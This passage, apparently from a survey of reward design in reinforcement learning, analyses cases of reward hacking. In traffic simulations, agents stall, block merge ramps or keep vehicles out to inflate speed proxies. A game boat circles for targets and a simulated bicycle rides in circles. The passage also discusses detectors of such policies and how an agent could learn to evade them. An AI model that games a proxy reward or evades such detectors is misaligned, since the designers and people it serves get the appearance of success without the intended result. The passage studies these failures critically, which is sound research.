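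The flow figures fit this description. The ramp supplies at most about 200 vehicles per hour, so most of the 271 per hour that left could have come from there, even though the main road is planned to carry ten times as much traffic. Inflow exceeded outflow by 295 vehicles per hour. If these rates cover the full 1,000 seconds and the road started out nearly empty, about 82 vehicles were still on it at the end. Spread over the 600 metres before the junction, they would have 7.3 metres each, which is a car's length and a short gap.

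Cui and colleagues describe the policy as trapped in a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it do not raise the return although a very different policy would. They explain that early in training, a vehicle collects more reward the longer it stays on the road. The discounted returns support their account. In the stalled traffic, the average per-step reward is 1.54/30, or 0.051, which would give a discounted return of about 26 if it continued forever. A vehicle that crosses a free-flowing road at 16 metres per second collects about 43. A typical vehicle would therefore do better if all vehicles kept moving, but a single vehicle at the end of the road still gains nothing by leaving, because it would exchange a small positive reward for zero.

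### Comparing the results with the threshold

Under the threshold rule with γ = 0.998, a vehicle gains by leaving at once if its exit payoff exceeds 500 times its per-step reward, c. The value of c depends on traffic, so the thresholds below use the average speed measured under each reward, again with a speed limit of 30 metres per second. (The 2,000-step cap lowers the threshold by less than 2% for a vehicle that enters at the start, and by more for later arrivals.)

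| η₁ / η₂ | Exit bonus | Per-step reward | Threshold | Incentive under the rule | Outflow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −500 | Leave | 1,750 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 | −0.85 | −427 | Leave | 1,622 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 20 | −0.24 | −120 | Leave | 1,750 |
| 0 / 1 | 20 | 0.44 | 219 | Stay | 1,745 |
| 0 / 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 26 | Stay | 271 |

The rule gives the right answer in the last row and in all seven versions with a weight of at least 0.5 on the time penalty. It gives the wrong answer for the speed term with a bonus of 20. That bonus is less than a tenth of the threshold, yet the vehicles left the road almost as soon as they did under a pure time penalty. The speed limit cannot explain the error, because it would have to exceed 300 metres per second to lower the threshold to 20.

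A more likely explanation is that the rule treats c as fixed, whereas a vehicle that lingers on a single-lane road lowers the average speed and therefore its own reward. If most of the traffic is queuing behind an autonomous vehicle and moving at its pace, the average speed is close to the vehicle's own speed, and the route-length calculation applies again. The speed rewards then add up to about 47 at any pace, and only the bonus depends on the length of the trip, because discounting shrinks it a little with every step. The vehicle therefore gains by leaving early, even with a small bonus.

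The argument is weaker for a vehicle that stops before the junction, since the ramp traffic keeps moving. The threshold is then 26, the value for the stalled road, which is not far above the bonus of 20. Even 26 may be too high, because the measured speed of 1.54 metres per second is an average over the whole episode, and the traffic probably moved faster while the road was filling up. If it ran at 15 metres per second for the first 50 seconds, it averaged only 0.83 for the rest of the episode, which would put the threshold at 14. A bonus of 20 would then be enough incentive for a vehicle to leave the jam.

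Some incentive to delay remains in free-flowing traffic. At an average speed of 13.11 metres per second, one more step on the road adds 0.44 to a vehicle's reward, while postponing the bonus by a step subtracts only 0.002 × 20 = 0.04. A vehicle could gain from this for as long as the cars around it kept moving, and there are signs that some did. Average speed under this reward is lower than under any of the other successful versions, and its 95% confidence interval is ±1.09 metres per second, against ±0.23 or less in every other row. Traffic must have been much slower in some of the 100 test simulations than in others, although outflow hardly varied. Zhang, Macke and colleagues report speed alongside outflow in *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction* because congested and free-flowing roads can have the same throughput. They trained their own vehicles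 for a wider range of traffic conditions, using the same combination of time penalty, average speed and exit bonus.

The weak result for weights of 0.9 and 0.1 without a bonus is puzzling for a different reason. The per-step reward is always between −0.9 and −0.8, so the vehicles have a strong reason to leave, and they do. But outflow is 128 vehicles per hour lower than under the time penalty alone. Adding the bonus raises outflow by 169 vehicles per hour, or 10%, yet it should hardly change the incentive to leave, since finishing one step sooner is worth about 0.85 without the bonus and 0.89 with it.

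Chance in training could explain much of the difference. Cui and colleagues trained three policies for each version of the reward, kept the one with the highest return, and tested it in 100 simulations, with the same random arrivals of vehicles for each version. The confidence intervals of a few vehicles per hour therefore reflect variation in traffic but not variation between training runs, which was probably much larger. Cui and colleagues warn that performance varied widely during training and that the policies did not always reach the reported results. Other design choices also had effects of this size. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and the bonus, outflow ranged from 1,601 to 1,791 depending on which sensor readings the vehicles received.

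For the same reason, the table is weak evidence that the best mixture is better than a time penalty with a bonus. The difference is 25 vehicles per hour, and outflow does not rise steadily with the speed weight. Some weight on speed could plausibly help, because a vehicle penalized only for its own time gains nothing by opening a gap for a merging car, whereas the speed term rewards it for the smoother traffic, at least until it leaves. Cui and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that mixtures did better than time penalties alone. But only the collapse to 271 vehicles per hour is too large a result in the table to attribute to an unlucky set of training runs without further evidence.

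The time penalty was easier to get right here than in the driving tasks of the previous section. The simulator enforces safe distances and limits on braking, so a vehicle could not end the episode early by crashing and could stop the penalties only by reaching the end of the road.

### A shared reward that stops at the exit

A time penalty is also harder to use if vehicles should sometimes wait. *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL* (Vinitsky, Lichtle et al., 2020) studies such a case in a scaled-down model of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. If fewer than about 2,300 vehicles per hour arrive, they all get through. Above about 2,500, a jam almost always forms, and outflow drops to roughly 1,550. The jam lasts until inflow has been low for a long time. To prevent jams, autonomous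 vehicles have to stop occasionally at the entrance to the bottleneck and hold back the human drivers behind them.

At each step, Vinitsky and colleagues gave every autonomous vehicle on the road the same reward, equal to the number of vehicles that had just left the network divided by 50. This rewards outflow, which they wanted to increase. But although the vehicles share the reward, each stops receiving it when it leaves, so each can collect more by staying longer. At an outflow of 1,800 vehicles per hour, a vehicle earns about 0.025 per step of 2.5 seconds. It collects 1 point if it leaves after 100 seconds and 10 if it stays for the full 1,000 seconds. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a "perverse incentive" to remain on the road for longer than is good for traffic.

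They illustrate it with a game between two vehicles at the entrance to a bottleneck. Each vehicle can go or wait. If both go, they cause congestion, and outflow is worth 1 to each vehicle. If only one goes, traffic flows freely and outflow is worth 2. If neither goes, there is no outflow. In the first version of the game, a vehicle keeps receiving the shared reward after it leaves. The payoffs are as follows, with vehicle 1's first in each pair.

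| | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle 1 goes | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Vehicle 1 waits | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each vehicle does best by choosing the opposite of what the other does. If neither vehicle chooses at random, the game has two Nash equilibria (outcomes in which neither vehicle can gain by changing only its own choice). In both, one vehicle goes while the other waits, which is also the best outcome for traffic. If both wait, either can raise its payoff from 0 to 2 by going.

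In the second version, a vehicle stops receiving rewards when it exits, as in an open network. A vehicle that goes alone has already left when the outflow is counted, so it receives 0.

| | Vehicle 2 goes | Vehicle 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle 1 goes | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Vehicle 1 waits | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |

If vehicle 2 goes, vehicle 1 receives 2 for waiting and 1 for going. If vehicle 2 waits, vehicle 1 receives 0 either way. Waiting is therefore weakly dominant, since it is never worse than going and sometimes better. Both vehicles waiting is now a Nash equilibrium, though a weak one, because a vehicle that goes instead loses nothing. The good outcome, with one vehicle going, is still an equilibrium, but the vehicle that goes gains nothing over waiting.

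(The second table keeps the payoff of 1 for two vehicles that both go, although a strict reading would give them 0, because both have left. Perhaps the congestion holds them on the road long enough to collect something. Waiting is weakly dominant with either number.)

The game also shows how learning could drift towards a standstill. Let q be the probability that the other vehicle goes. In the second version, going has an expected payoff of q and waiting has 2q, so waiting is better whenever q is above zero. As vehicles learn to wait, q falls and the advantage of waiting shrinks. The advantage disappears once every vehicle waits, but nothing pushes the vehicles back towards going. In the first version, going has an expected payoff of 2 − q and waiting still has 2q, so going is better when q is below two-thirds. Vehicles that wait too often therefore have a reason to go more often. Vinitsky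 and colleagues similarly expect the standstill to be common in training, because vehicles that wait tend to accumulate a lot of reward.

In the actual bottleneck, a vehicle that waits at the front of a lane may not even reduce the shared reward. *From sim-to-real* (Vinitsky, 2022) describes a centrally controlled version of the bridge in which one learning algorithm blocked a lane. Fewer vehicles then had to merge, and outflow rose, but the vehicles in that lane were stuck. In the single-lane merge of Cui and colleagues, a vehicle that blocks the road slows most of the traffic and so reduces its own reward. With several lanes, the other vehicles can keep moving, so the blocking vehicle can keep collecting reward.

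### Paying vehicles for longer or keeping them on the road

The direct fix is to keep rewarding vehicles after they leave, which restores the first version of the game. Vinitsky and colleagues rejected this because it would make the rewards very noisy. A vehicle that left early would receive most of its return for traffic it had hardly influenced, making it harder for the learning algorithm to identify which of its actions had been useful. This is already difficult because 20 or more steps can pass between a vehicle's decision to enter the bottleneck and any resulting reward.

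They kept the vehicles in the network instead. In training, the simulator first runs for 300 seconds without control to fill the road. After that, any vehicle that reaches the exit returns to the entrance and drives the route again. No vehicle can lengthen its episode by waiting, because every episode lasts until the end of the simulation. All the vehicles collect the same rewards over the same period, so a change that raises one vehicle's return raises the return of every vehicle.

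Rerouting could also lead a vehicle to learn to influence the bottleneck on one lap in order to benefit on the next, which makes no sense on a real bridge. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore turned rerouting off when they tested the trained policies. With 3,500 vehicles arriving per hour, the vehicles with the most sensor information achieved an outflow of 1,817 per hour when 5% of traffic was autonomous and 2,034 when 40% was, compared with about 1,550 without control. These figures come from the best of 35 training runs for each setting.

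In the tests, vehicles trained with rerouting did not wait too long after it was turned off. Vinitsky and colleagues report no training run without rerouting, so the tests do not show that it was necessary. The researchers base their case for the stay incentive in the bottleneck on the two-vehicle game. In the experiment of Cui and colleagues, vehicles came to a halt under another shared reward that a vehicle stops receiving when it exits. This adds some indirect support, but the reward there was average speed and the road had one lane.

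The repairs that Cui and colleagues used would also work in the game if they were small enough. Suppose each vehicle receives a bonus b for going, on top of the payoffs in the second table. If the other vehicle waits, going earns b instead of 0, so any positive bonus rules out the standstill. If the other vehicle goes, going earns 1 + b and waiting earns 2, so a bonus above 1 makes both vehicles go and causes the congestion that the designer wants to avoid. A penalty for waiting has the same effect and the same upper limit.

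Between 0 and 1, the size of the bonus determines how often the vehicles go. If both follow the same policy and cannot tell whose turn it is, they settle where going and waiting are equally good:

q + b = 2q

The solution is q = b, so with a bonus of 0.1 each vehicle goes one time in ten. The best value of q for two such vehicles is two-thirds, which is also where they settle in the first version of the game. To choose a bonus that produces this value, the designer would have to know how much harm congestion does. Rerouting and continued reward produce the same result without that knowledge, because they change only how long each vehicle receives the outflow reward.

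## Average speed as the reward for a whole road network

A single controller that steers all the autonomous vehicles on a road collects reward for a fixed time, even if some vehicles leave early. It therefore has no incentive to delay their exits in order to collect reward for longer. Average speed can still fail as its reward, because the average includes only vehicles on the road, and the controller can influence which vehicles those are. In a merge experiment by Cui and colleagues, a controller trained on average speed raised it to more than two and a half times the level with human drivers, but fewer vehicles reached the end of the road.

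### When average speed and average delay agree

Suppose q vehicles enter a road every second, the road is L metres long, and a vehicle spends W seconds on it on average. In steady traffic, q vehicles also leave every second after covering L metres each, so the vehicles on the road together cover qL metres per second. There are qW of them at any time. Dividing the distance by the number of vehicles gives

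average speed = qL/(qW) = L/W

Average delay is W minus the time the trip would take on an empty road. If q is fixed, a policy that raises average speed must lower W, which reduces delay and increases outflow. In an episode of T seconds that starts with an empty road, qT vehicles enter and about qW are still on the road at the end, so about q(T − W) leave. As Cui and colleagues note, average speed, delay and outflow all rank policies in the same order when inflow is constant.

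However, the inflow q cancels out of the formula for average speed, so a controller is not penalized for halving the inflow. Its reward usually rises, because the remaining vehicles have more room.

For example, suppose a vehicle arrives at a one-kilometre road every 2 seconds. If all of them enter at once, traffic moves at 10 metres per second, each trip takes 100 seconds, and 50 vehicles are on the road. Now suppose the controller lets in one vehicle every 3 seconds, and traffic speeds up to 20 metres per second. Each trip takes 50 seconds, about 17 vehicles are on the road, and average speed has doubled. But after half an hour, 900 vehicles have arrived and only 600 have entered. The last of the 300 outside will wait 15 minutes for a trip that is 50 seconds shorter. The average journey for everyone who arrived, including the wait, takes 500 seconds, five times as long as before.

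The simulator can add a vehicle only when there is space at the start of the road, so the controller can hold back incoming vehicles without a gate by slowing an autonomous vehicle just after it enters.

### The centralised merge experiment

Cui and colleagues tested this on the merge from the previous section, with a total target inflow of 2,200 vehicles per hour. One neural network received the speeds and gaps around up to five autonomous vehicles and set the acceleration of each. They trained it with three rewards. The first was the average speed of all vehicles on the road, and the second was the number of vehicles that left in each step. The third was Flow's own benchmark reward, which measures how far the vehicles' speeds are from a desired speed and penalises autonomous vehicles for following too closely.

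The last column below is an estimate that assumes the inflow figures cover the full 1,000 seconds of an episode, in which 611 vehicles should have entered.

| Reward | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Inflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles still outside at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers only | 1,558 | 1,725 | 7.27 | 132 |
| Average speed | 1,379 | 1,408 | 19.34 | 220 |
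| Flow benchmark | 1,725 | 1,769 | 18.95 | 120 |
| Outflow | 1,804 | 1,865 | 16.21 | 93 |

The average-speed reward produced the highest average speed but the lowest outflow, 11% below the human level. Training succeeded in raising the proxy, average speed, unlike in the experiment where each vehicle received the average speed as its own reward and traffic almost stopped.

The inflow figures are good evidence that the controller kept vehicles out. With human drivers, inflow falls short of the target because congestion reaches back to the entrance, but there was little congestion under the average-speed reward. At 19.34 metres per second and this rate of flow, the main road holds about 14 vehicles, or one every 50 metres, yet more vehicles were stuck outside than with human drivers. If those vehicles are counted as standing still, human drivers have the higher average speed. At the end of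 an episode, the controller had about 8 vehicles on the road and 220 outside, which gives an average of 0.7 metres per second, compared with 1.9 metres per second for human drivers, who had 46 on the road and 132 outside.

Why the Flow benchmark reward did so much better is less clear, since it also ignores vehicles outside the network. Part of the reason may be that it takes the square root of the summed squared differences from the desired speed, so one very slow vehicle has a large effect. If one vehicle in ten stands still while the others drive at the desired speed, average speed falls by 10%, but the speed term of the Flow reward falls by 32%. Blocking the entrance with a slow vehicle therefore lowers the Flow reward more than it lowers average speed. Cui and colleagues did not test this explanation.

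The differences in inflow and outflow are large compared with the variation between test simulations, but they again come from the best of three training runs for each reward, and from one small road. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers had generally tested such driving policies only under the conditions used in training.

### Outflow as the replacement

Outflow is harder to inflate than average speed because only vehicles that enter the network can leave it. A controller that holds vehicles back may speed up the rest, but eventually fewer vehicles exit. Over an episode of fixed length, the sum of the per-step rewards is also exactly proportional to the outflow that the designer wants to increase.

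That sum does not depend on which vehicles get through. The ramp carries 200 vehicles per hour. If closing it let 250 more per hour through on the main road, outflow would rise by 50 vehicles per hour, but the drivers on the ramp would wait indefinitely. Cui and colleagues mention minimising the longest delay of any vehicle as a possible remedy, but they do not pursue it.

Outflow can also hide delays that everyone shares. If demand later drops below the road's capacity, the backlog clears and the final count is the same as if nobody had waited. *Cooperative Cruising* (Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues, 2024) therefore warns that throughput depends on how long the simulation runs.

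Another problem is that on a long road, vehicles that enter late in an episode add almost nothing to the reward, however well the controller handles them. Cui and colleagues also simulated part of Interstate 696 in Michigan, with 3.1 km before the merge and 5.1 km after it. At the human drivers' average speed of 16 metres per second, the trip takes about 500 of the episode's 1,000 seconds, so the problem affects every vehicle that enters in the second half.

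A controller trained on outflow for this whole road, with up to 30 autonomous vehicles, produced an outflow of only 367 vehicles per hour, against 937 for human drivers. Inflow fell from 2,185 to 562 while average speed rose to 19.57 metres per second. This looks like the speed manipulation, even though speed was not the reward. The policy was far from the best available for outflow, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the number of controlled vehicles, the noise in a reward that depends mostly on other traffic, and the long delay before an action affects the exit. When they used the controller trained on the short road, and only in a window around the junction, outflow rose to 1,017.

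### Holding one car still to speed up the rest

A controller can also raise average speed by delaying one of the vehicles included in the average. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied a merge in which the autonomous car comes from the ramp and the cars on the highway have human drivers. The true reward was based on short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaced commute time with the mean velocity of all the cars.

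Policies with small neural networks merged the car onto the highway, and the cars behind it slowed down a little. Policies with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Mean velocity went up because the cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered the stopped car, no longer had to brake. Average commute time also went up, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 drive at 18 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the others drive at 20, and the mean velocity of the 21 cars is 400/21, or 19.05, so the reward is higher when the ramp car waits. Over one kilometre, each highway driver saves 5.6 seconds. Together they save less than two minutes, so if the ramp car waits two minutes or more, it loses more time than the others save. The formula L/W does not rule this out, because it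 assumes that every vehicle that enters also leaves.

Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated tasks and sorted them into three types. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, the proxy uses the wrong quantity to measure a concept, such as velocity instead of commute time to measure congestion. In an error of scope, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

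For each proxy, they trained networks of different sizes and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
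| Traffic | Velocity measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic response | Health costs underweighted | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic response | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Smooth movement underweighted | Misweighting | No | No |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

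Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them suddenly. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions. In the merge, the transition occurs at the point where the networks stop merging the car and start holding it still.

One of the harmless rows still contains a time-based exploit. With the shooting penalty, the game rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks mostly flew better and scored more points, but some agents found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, which let them collect the survival reward without flying anywhere.

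### Warning signs before the failure

A positive correlation between a proxy and the true reward is only weak evidence that the proxy is a good one. Pan and colleagues measured the Pearson correlation between the two, which runs from −1 (one rises as the other falls) to +1 (they rise together). They calculated it over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once for the version with the highest proxy reward. Of the proxies they tested, only the velocity proxy in the merge had a negative correlation. In other cases the correlation was clearly positive and reward hacking still occurred.

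The check would have exposed the velocity proxy, but the designer must measure commute times to run it. A designer who can measure them in the simulator could usually reward short commutes directly.

Pan and colleagues therefore also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy known to behave acceptably. The detector ran an unknown policy, compared the actions the two policies would take in the same situations, and combined the differences into a score that was higher the more the policies differed.

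Each detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. For the velocity proxy, the three detectors reached 53%, 55% and 71%. The test set had 7 problematic and 16 acceptable policies, or 112 pairs, of which the detectors ranked about 59, 62 and 80 correctly.

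The detectors did better on some other tasks, reaching up to 89% for a highway bottleneck, but each fell below 60% on at least one. This is likely because they measure how unusual a policy is, not whether it does harm. The trusted policy for the velocity proxy was a network with a single hidden layer of four units, and a larger network that merges more skilfully would also differ from it. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective but warn that the agent would then learn to get around it.

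### What small policies can show about scale

Pan and colleagues conclude that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more, and that reward hacking will become more pronounced as models grow unless designers take countermeasures. The merge supports a narrower claim. Holding the car still always scored higher on the proxy, but only the larger networks learned to do it, so a designer who had tested only small networks would have approved the reward.

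The evidence for a general scaling law is weaker. The networks were tiny, even though the number of parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. Moving from four hidden units to a few hundred may simply give a policy enough capacity to detect when stopping increases the reward. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of enlarging a network that already has this capacity.

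The abruptness may also come from the task. A car on a ramp either merges or doesn't, and a hesitant merge would score badly under both rewards. Even if the networks' ability improved smoothly with size, the true reward would jump at the size where the best policy they could find switched between merging and not merging. The jump is a problem for a designer monitoring the system whatever its cause, because the trend across smaller networks would not predict it. But it does not necessarily mean that large models in general change suddenly.

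Pan and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks are not always more capable, so they varied three other things as a check. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. Better infection data in the epidemic task had a similar but smaller effect. In the video game, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy in that test underweighted movement, and it had done no harm when only network size varied. All three results are in the expected direction. In the first two, though, the agents lost true reward without gaining proxy reward, so greater skill at the proxy cannot be the whole explanation.

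The researchers designed the proxies to be faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice. The count also depends on what they chose as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counts as a failure only because the true reward was the cost of treatment.

Later researchers have reused the merge scenario to test fixes for reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how, under the policy that maximizes mean velocity, autonomous vehicles block the ramp so that others cannot merge. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adapts the same scenario, with a true reward for low commute times and gentle acceleration. This reuse supports the claim that the velocity proxy rewards blocking.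 The claim about network size needs separate evidence from repeated training runs at each size.

### Counting vehicles that wait outside

Veksler and colleagues kept speed as their measure but changed which vehicles it covers. Their controller sets the following distance for automated vehicles near a merge. The measure includes each vehicle from the time it was due to enter the simulation and counts its speed as 0 until it enters.

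The reward at each step adds up, over all vehicles due by that time,

(v − v_free)/v_free × Δt

where v is the vehicle's speed, v_free is the speed limit and Δt is the length of the step. (They also divide by a constant to keep the numbers small.) A vehicle at the speed limit contributes 0, and a vehicle that is standing still or waiting outside contributes −1 per second. Over a complete trip of W seconds and L metres, the contributions add up to

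−(W − L/v_free)

which is the vehicle's delay with a minus sign. The controller can't improve the total by excluding vehicles, because the schedule of arrivals is fixed in advance.

In the earlier example with a kilometre of road, suppose the speed limit is 25 metres per second. If all 50 vehicles are on the road at 10 metres per second, each loses 0.6 points per second, for a total of 30. When the controller restricts entry, the 17 vehicles on the road lose only about 3 points per second in total, but each vehicle waiting outside loses a full point. Restricting entry therefore gives the worse reward at each step once 27 vehicles are waiting, which happens in less than three minutes.

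For evaluation, Veksler and colleagues used a slightly different measure, the average percentage change in each vehicle's speed compared with human-driven traffic. They say it rules out blocking traffic as a viable strategy. It does remove the incentive for large-scale blocking, but a vehicle's speed can fall by at most 100%, however long it waits. If one car never gets in and 21 others each go 5% faster, the average still improves. The delay reward used in training is stricter because it penalizes every second of waiting until the simulation ends.

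In simulations of a 2 km section of Interstate 24 in Tennessee with every vehicle under its control, the trained controller raised this measure by up to 13% on a single-lane road and 7% on a four-lane one. The baselines were human drivers and a fixed following distance. These results show that the controller works, but not how much of the gain comes from counting the vehicles outside.

Other recent merging rewards keep a speed term and add a penalty for waiting. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) penalises the total time that vehicles spend below a minimum speed. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises queues on the approach to the merge and in the acceleration lane. Both penalties lower the reward for holding a car on the ramp, although any part of a queue beyond those two stretches would not add to the *Z-Merge* penalty.

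### Fuel and a target speed in a highway test

The largest road test of traffic-smoothing vehicles as of 2023 didn't use average speed as the reward at all. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe a controller for 100 Nissan Rogues on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Its aim was to save fuel by smoothing out stop-and-go waves. At each step in training, a vehicle received

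1 − c₁ × acceleration² − c₂ × (speed − target speed)² − c₃ × average fuel use − c₄ × gap violation

Fuel use is averaged over the controlled vehicle and the human-driven vehicles behind it. A central planner sets the target speed using live traffic data. The gap violation is 1 if the vehicle is too close to the car ahead or too far behind it. Driving faster or slower than the target lowers the reward, so a vehicle gains nothing by clearing the road ahead to speed up.

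Fuel use per second also has a loophole, because a car can minimise it by stopping. Jang and colleagues call this the "degenerate energy-optimal solution" and used the limit on the gap to prevent it. In an earlier version, software also forced the vehicle to accelerate when it fell more than 120 metres or six seconds behind. On the road, the controller could not choose a speed setting below 20 miles per hour.

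The first version of the reward penalized only fuel use and acceleration, and simulated cars crashed to avoid the penalties. The second added the constant 1 per step and a penalty for gap violations, but the crashes continued, as one would expect if the penalties still outweighed the constant. Crashes and stopping disappeared in the third version, which counted the fuel used by the 24 vehicles behind. In that version, the controller also received the recent speeds of the car ahead and took into account rewards further in the future. Since these changes were made together, their separate effects are unknown.

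Saving fuel also conflicts with keeping journey times short when the road is clear. In one simulation of free-flowing traffic, a controller designed for low speeds cut fuel use by 25% but also cut average speed by 28%. The team used it only below 60 miles per hour and switched to another controller above that. With this combination, fuel use and speed in free-flowing traffic were almost unchanged.

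### Why speed works for traffic lights

As a reward for controlling traffic lights, average speed has performed well and throughput badly. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared twelve rewards in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester. They trained ten agents with each reward and tested the best one in 100 scenarios at each of three demand levels. The table gives the average time a vehicle spent stopped, in seconds.

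| Reward or method | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed | 6.24 | 8.61 | 14.95 |
| Average speed × estimated demand | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Length of queues | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Time spent stopped | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Throughput | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| Conventional sensor-controlled lights | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

Agents rewarded for average speed even had less stopped time, the quantity in the table, than agents rewarded for reducing it. This result is compatible with the failures on highways, because vehicles waiting at a red light are still in the area where the agent measures speed and so lower the average. The agent could keep waiting vehicles out of the average only by letting a queue grow beyond that area, and by then it would already have lost a lot of reward.

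The poor result for throughput is more surprising, and Cabrejas Egea and colleagues do not explain it. It may arise because their agent is rewarded per decision, although its decisions vary in length. The agent can extend a green light by 0.6 seconds or change the lights, which takes longer because of safety intervals and minimum green times. The throughput reward is the number of vehicles that have crossed since the last decision, and the discount factor of 0.8 also applies per decision, not per second. Suppose an extension lets 0.3 vehicles through on average, while a change takes ten seconds and lets 3 through. Extending clears more vehicles per second (0.5 compared with 0.3), but changing earns ten times as much per decision, so an agent trained this way would keep changing the lights. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem with their outflow reward because all their steps had the same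 length.

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues offer a related explanation for the weak results of rewards based on delay or stopped time. Those rewards also depend on earlier steps, whereas speed and queue length describe the junction at a single moment.

Speed rewards for traffic lights leave out anyone who isn't in a vehicle. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) adds a term for pedestrians' waiting time. The printed formula adds this time to the reward instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake, since that would encourage the agent to keep pedestrians waiting.

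A more recent design gives speed a minor role. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) puts a weight of 0.7 on waiting time, 0.2 on speed and 0.1 on fuel. The waiting penalty stops growing once the average wait reaches 200 seconds, but higher speed still earns reward beyond that point.

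## Progress rewards that pay for going in circles

An inexperienced agent learns very little from a reward that arrives only at the end of a task, because it may never get that far. Designers therefore add intermediate rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. If the agent can lose its progress without penalty and make it again, it can collect the same rewards repeatedly until it finishes the task. This gives it a stay incentive even though the reward function contains no term for time.

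### A boat that circles for targets

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent that the company trained on the score. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

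The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It steered in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course in the normal way.

OpenAI does not give the value of a target or the length of a run, so this example uses invented figures with the same 20% gap. A run lasts up to 1,000 steps. Racing takes 900 steps and earns 1,000 points, while circling earns 1.2 points per step, or 1,200 in a full run. With a 300-point bonus for crossing the finish line and no discounting, the boat would race, but only after circling for 100 steps, so it would finish late, as the warehouse robot does. If targets never reappeared, the boat would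 have no incentive to keep circling, because a second lap of the lagoon would earn nothing.

Clark and Amodei suggest other remedies. An agent that imitates human players would head for the finish because nearly all human players do. A small amount of human feedback on whole runs might have been enough to stop the circling. Training on many similar games could also teach an agent that the goal of a race is to finish, although they warn that it might learn the wrong lesson, such as that leaving the road never matters much.

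### A bicycle with no charge for riding away

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing stage. At each step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, two measures of how the lean was changing, the angle of the handlebars and the speed at which they were turning. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and could also shift its weight. The only reward was a penalty for falling over.

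In one training run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. An agent that still falls this often will not find a goal a kilometre away by chance, and even a stable rider with no sense of direction would rarely reach it.

Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. When they did not penalize it for riding away, it learned to ride in circles.

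Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away. On a circle of diameter d, it gets d metres closer during half of each lap, so a lap of πd metres earns d points, or 0.32 points per metre, whatever the size of the circle. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. Circling earns as much after 3,142 metres and keeps earning, so without discounting or a time limit, no finite bonus at the goal would make riding there earn more than circling indefinitely.

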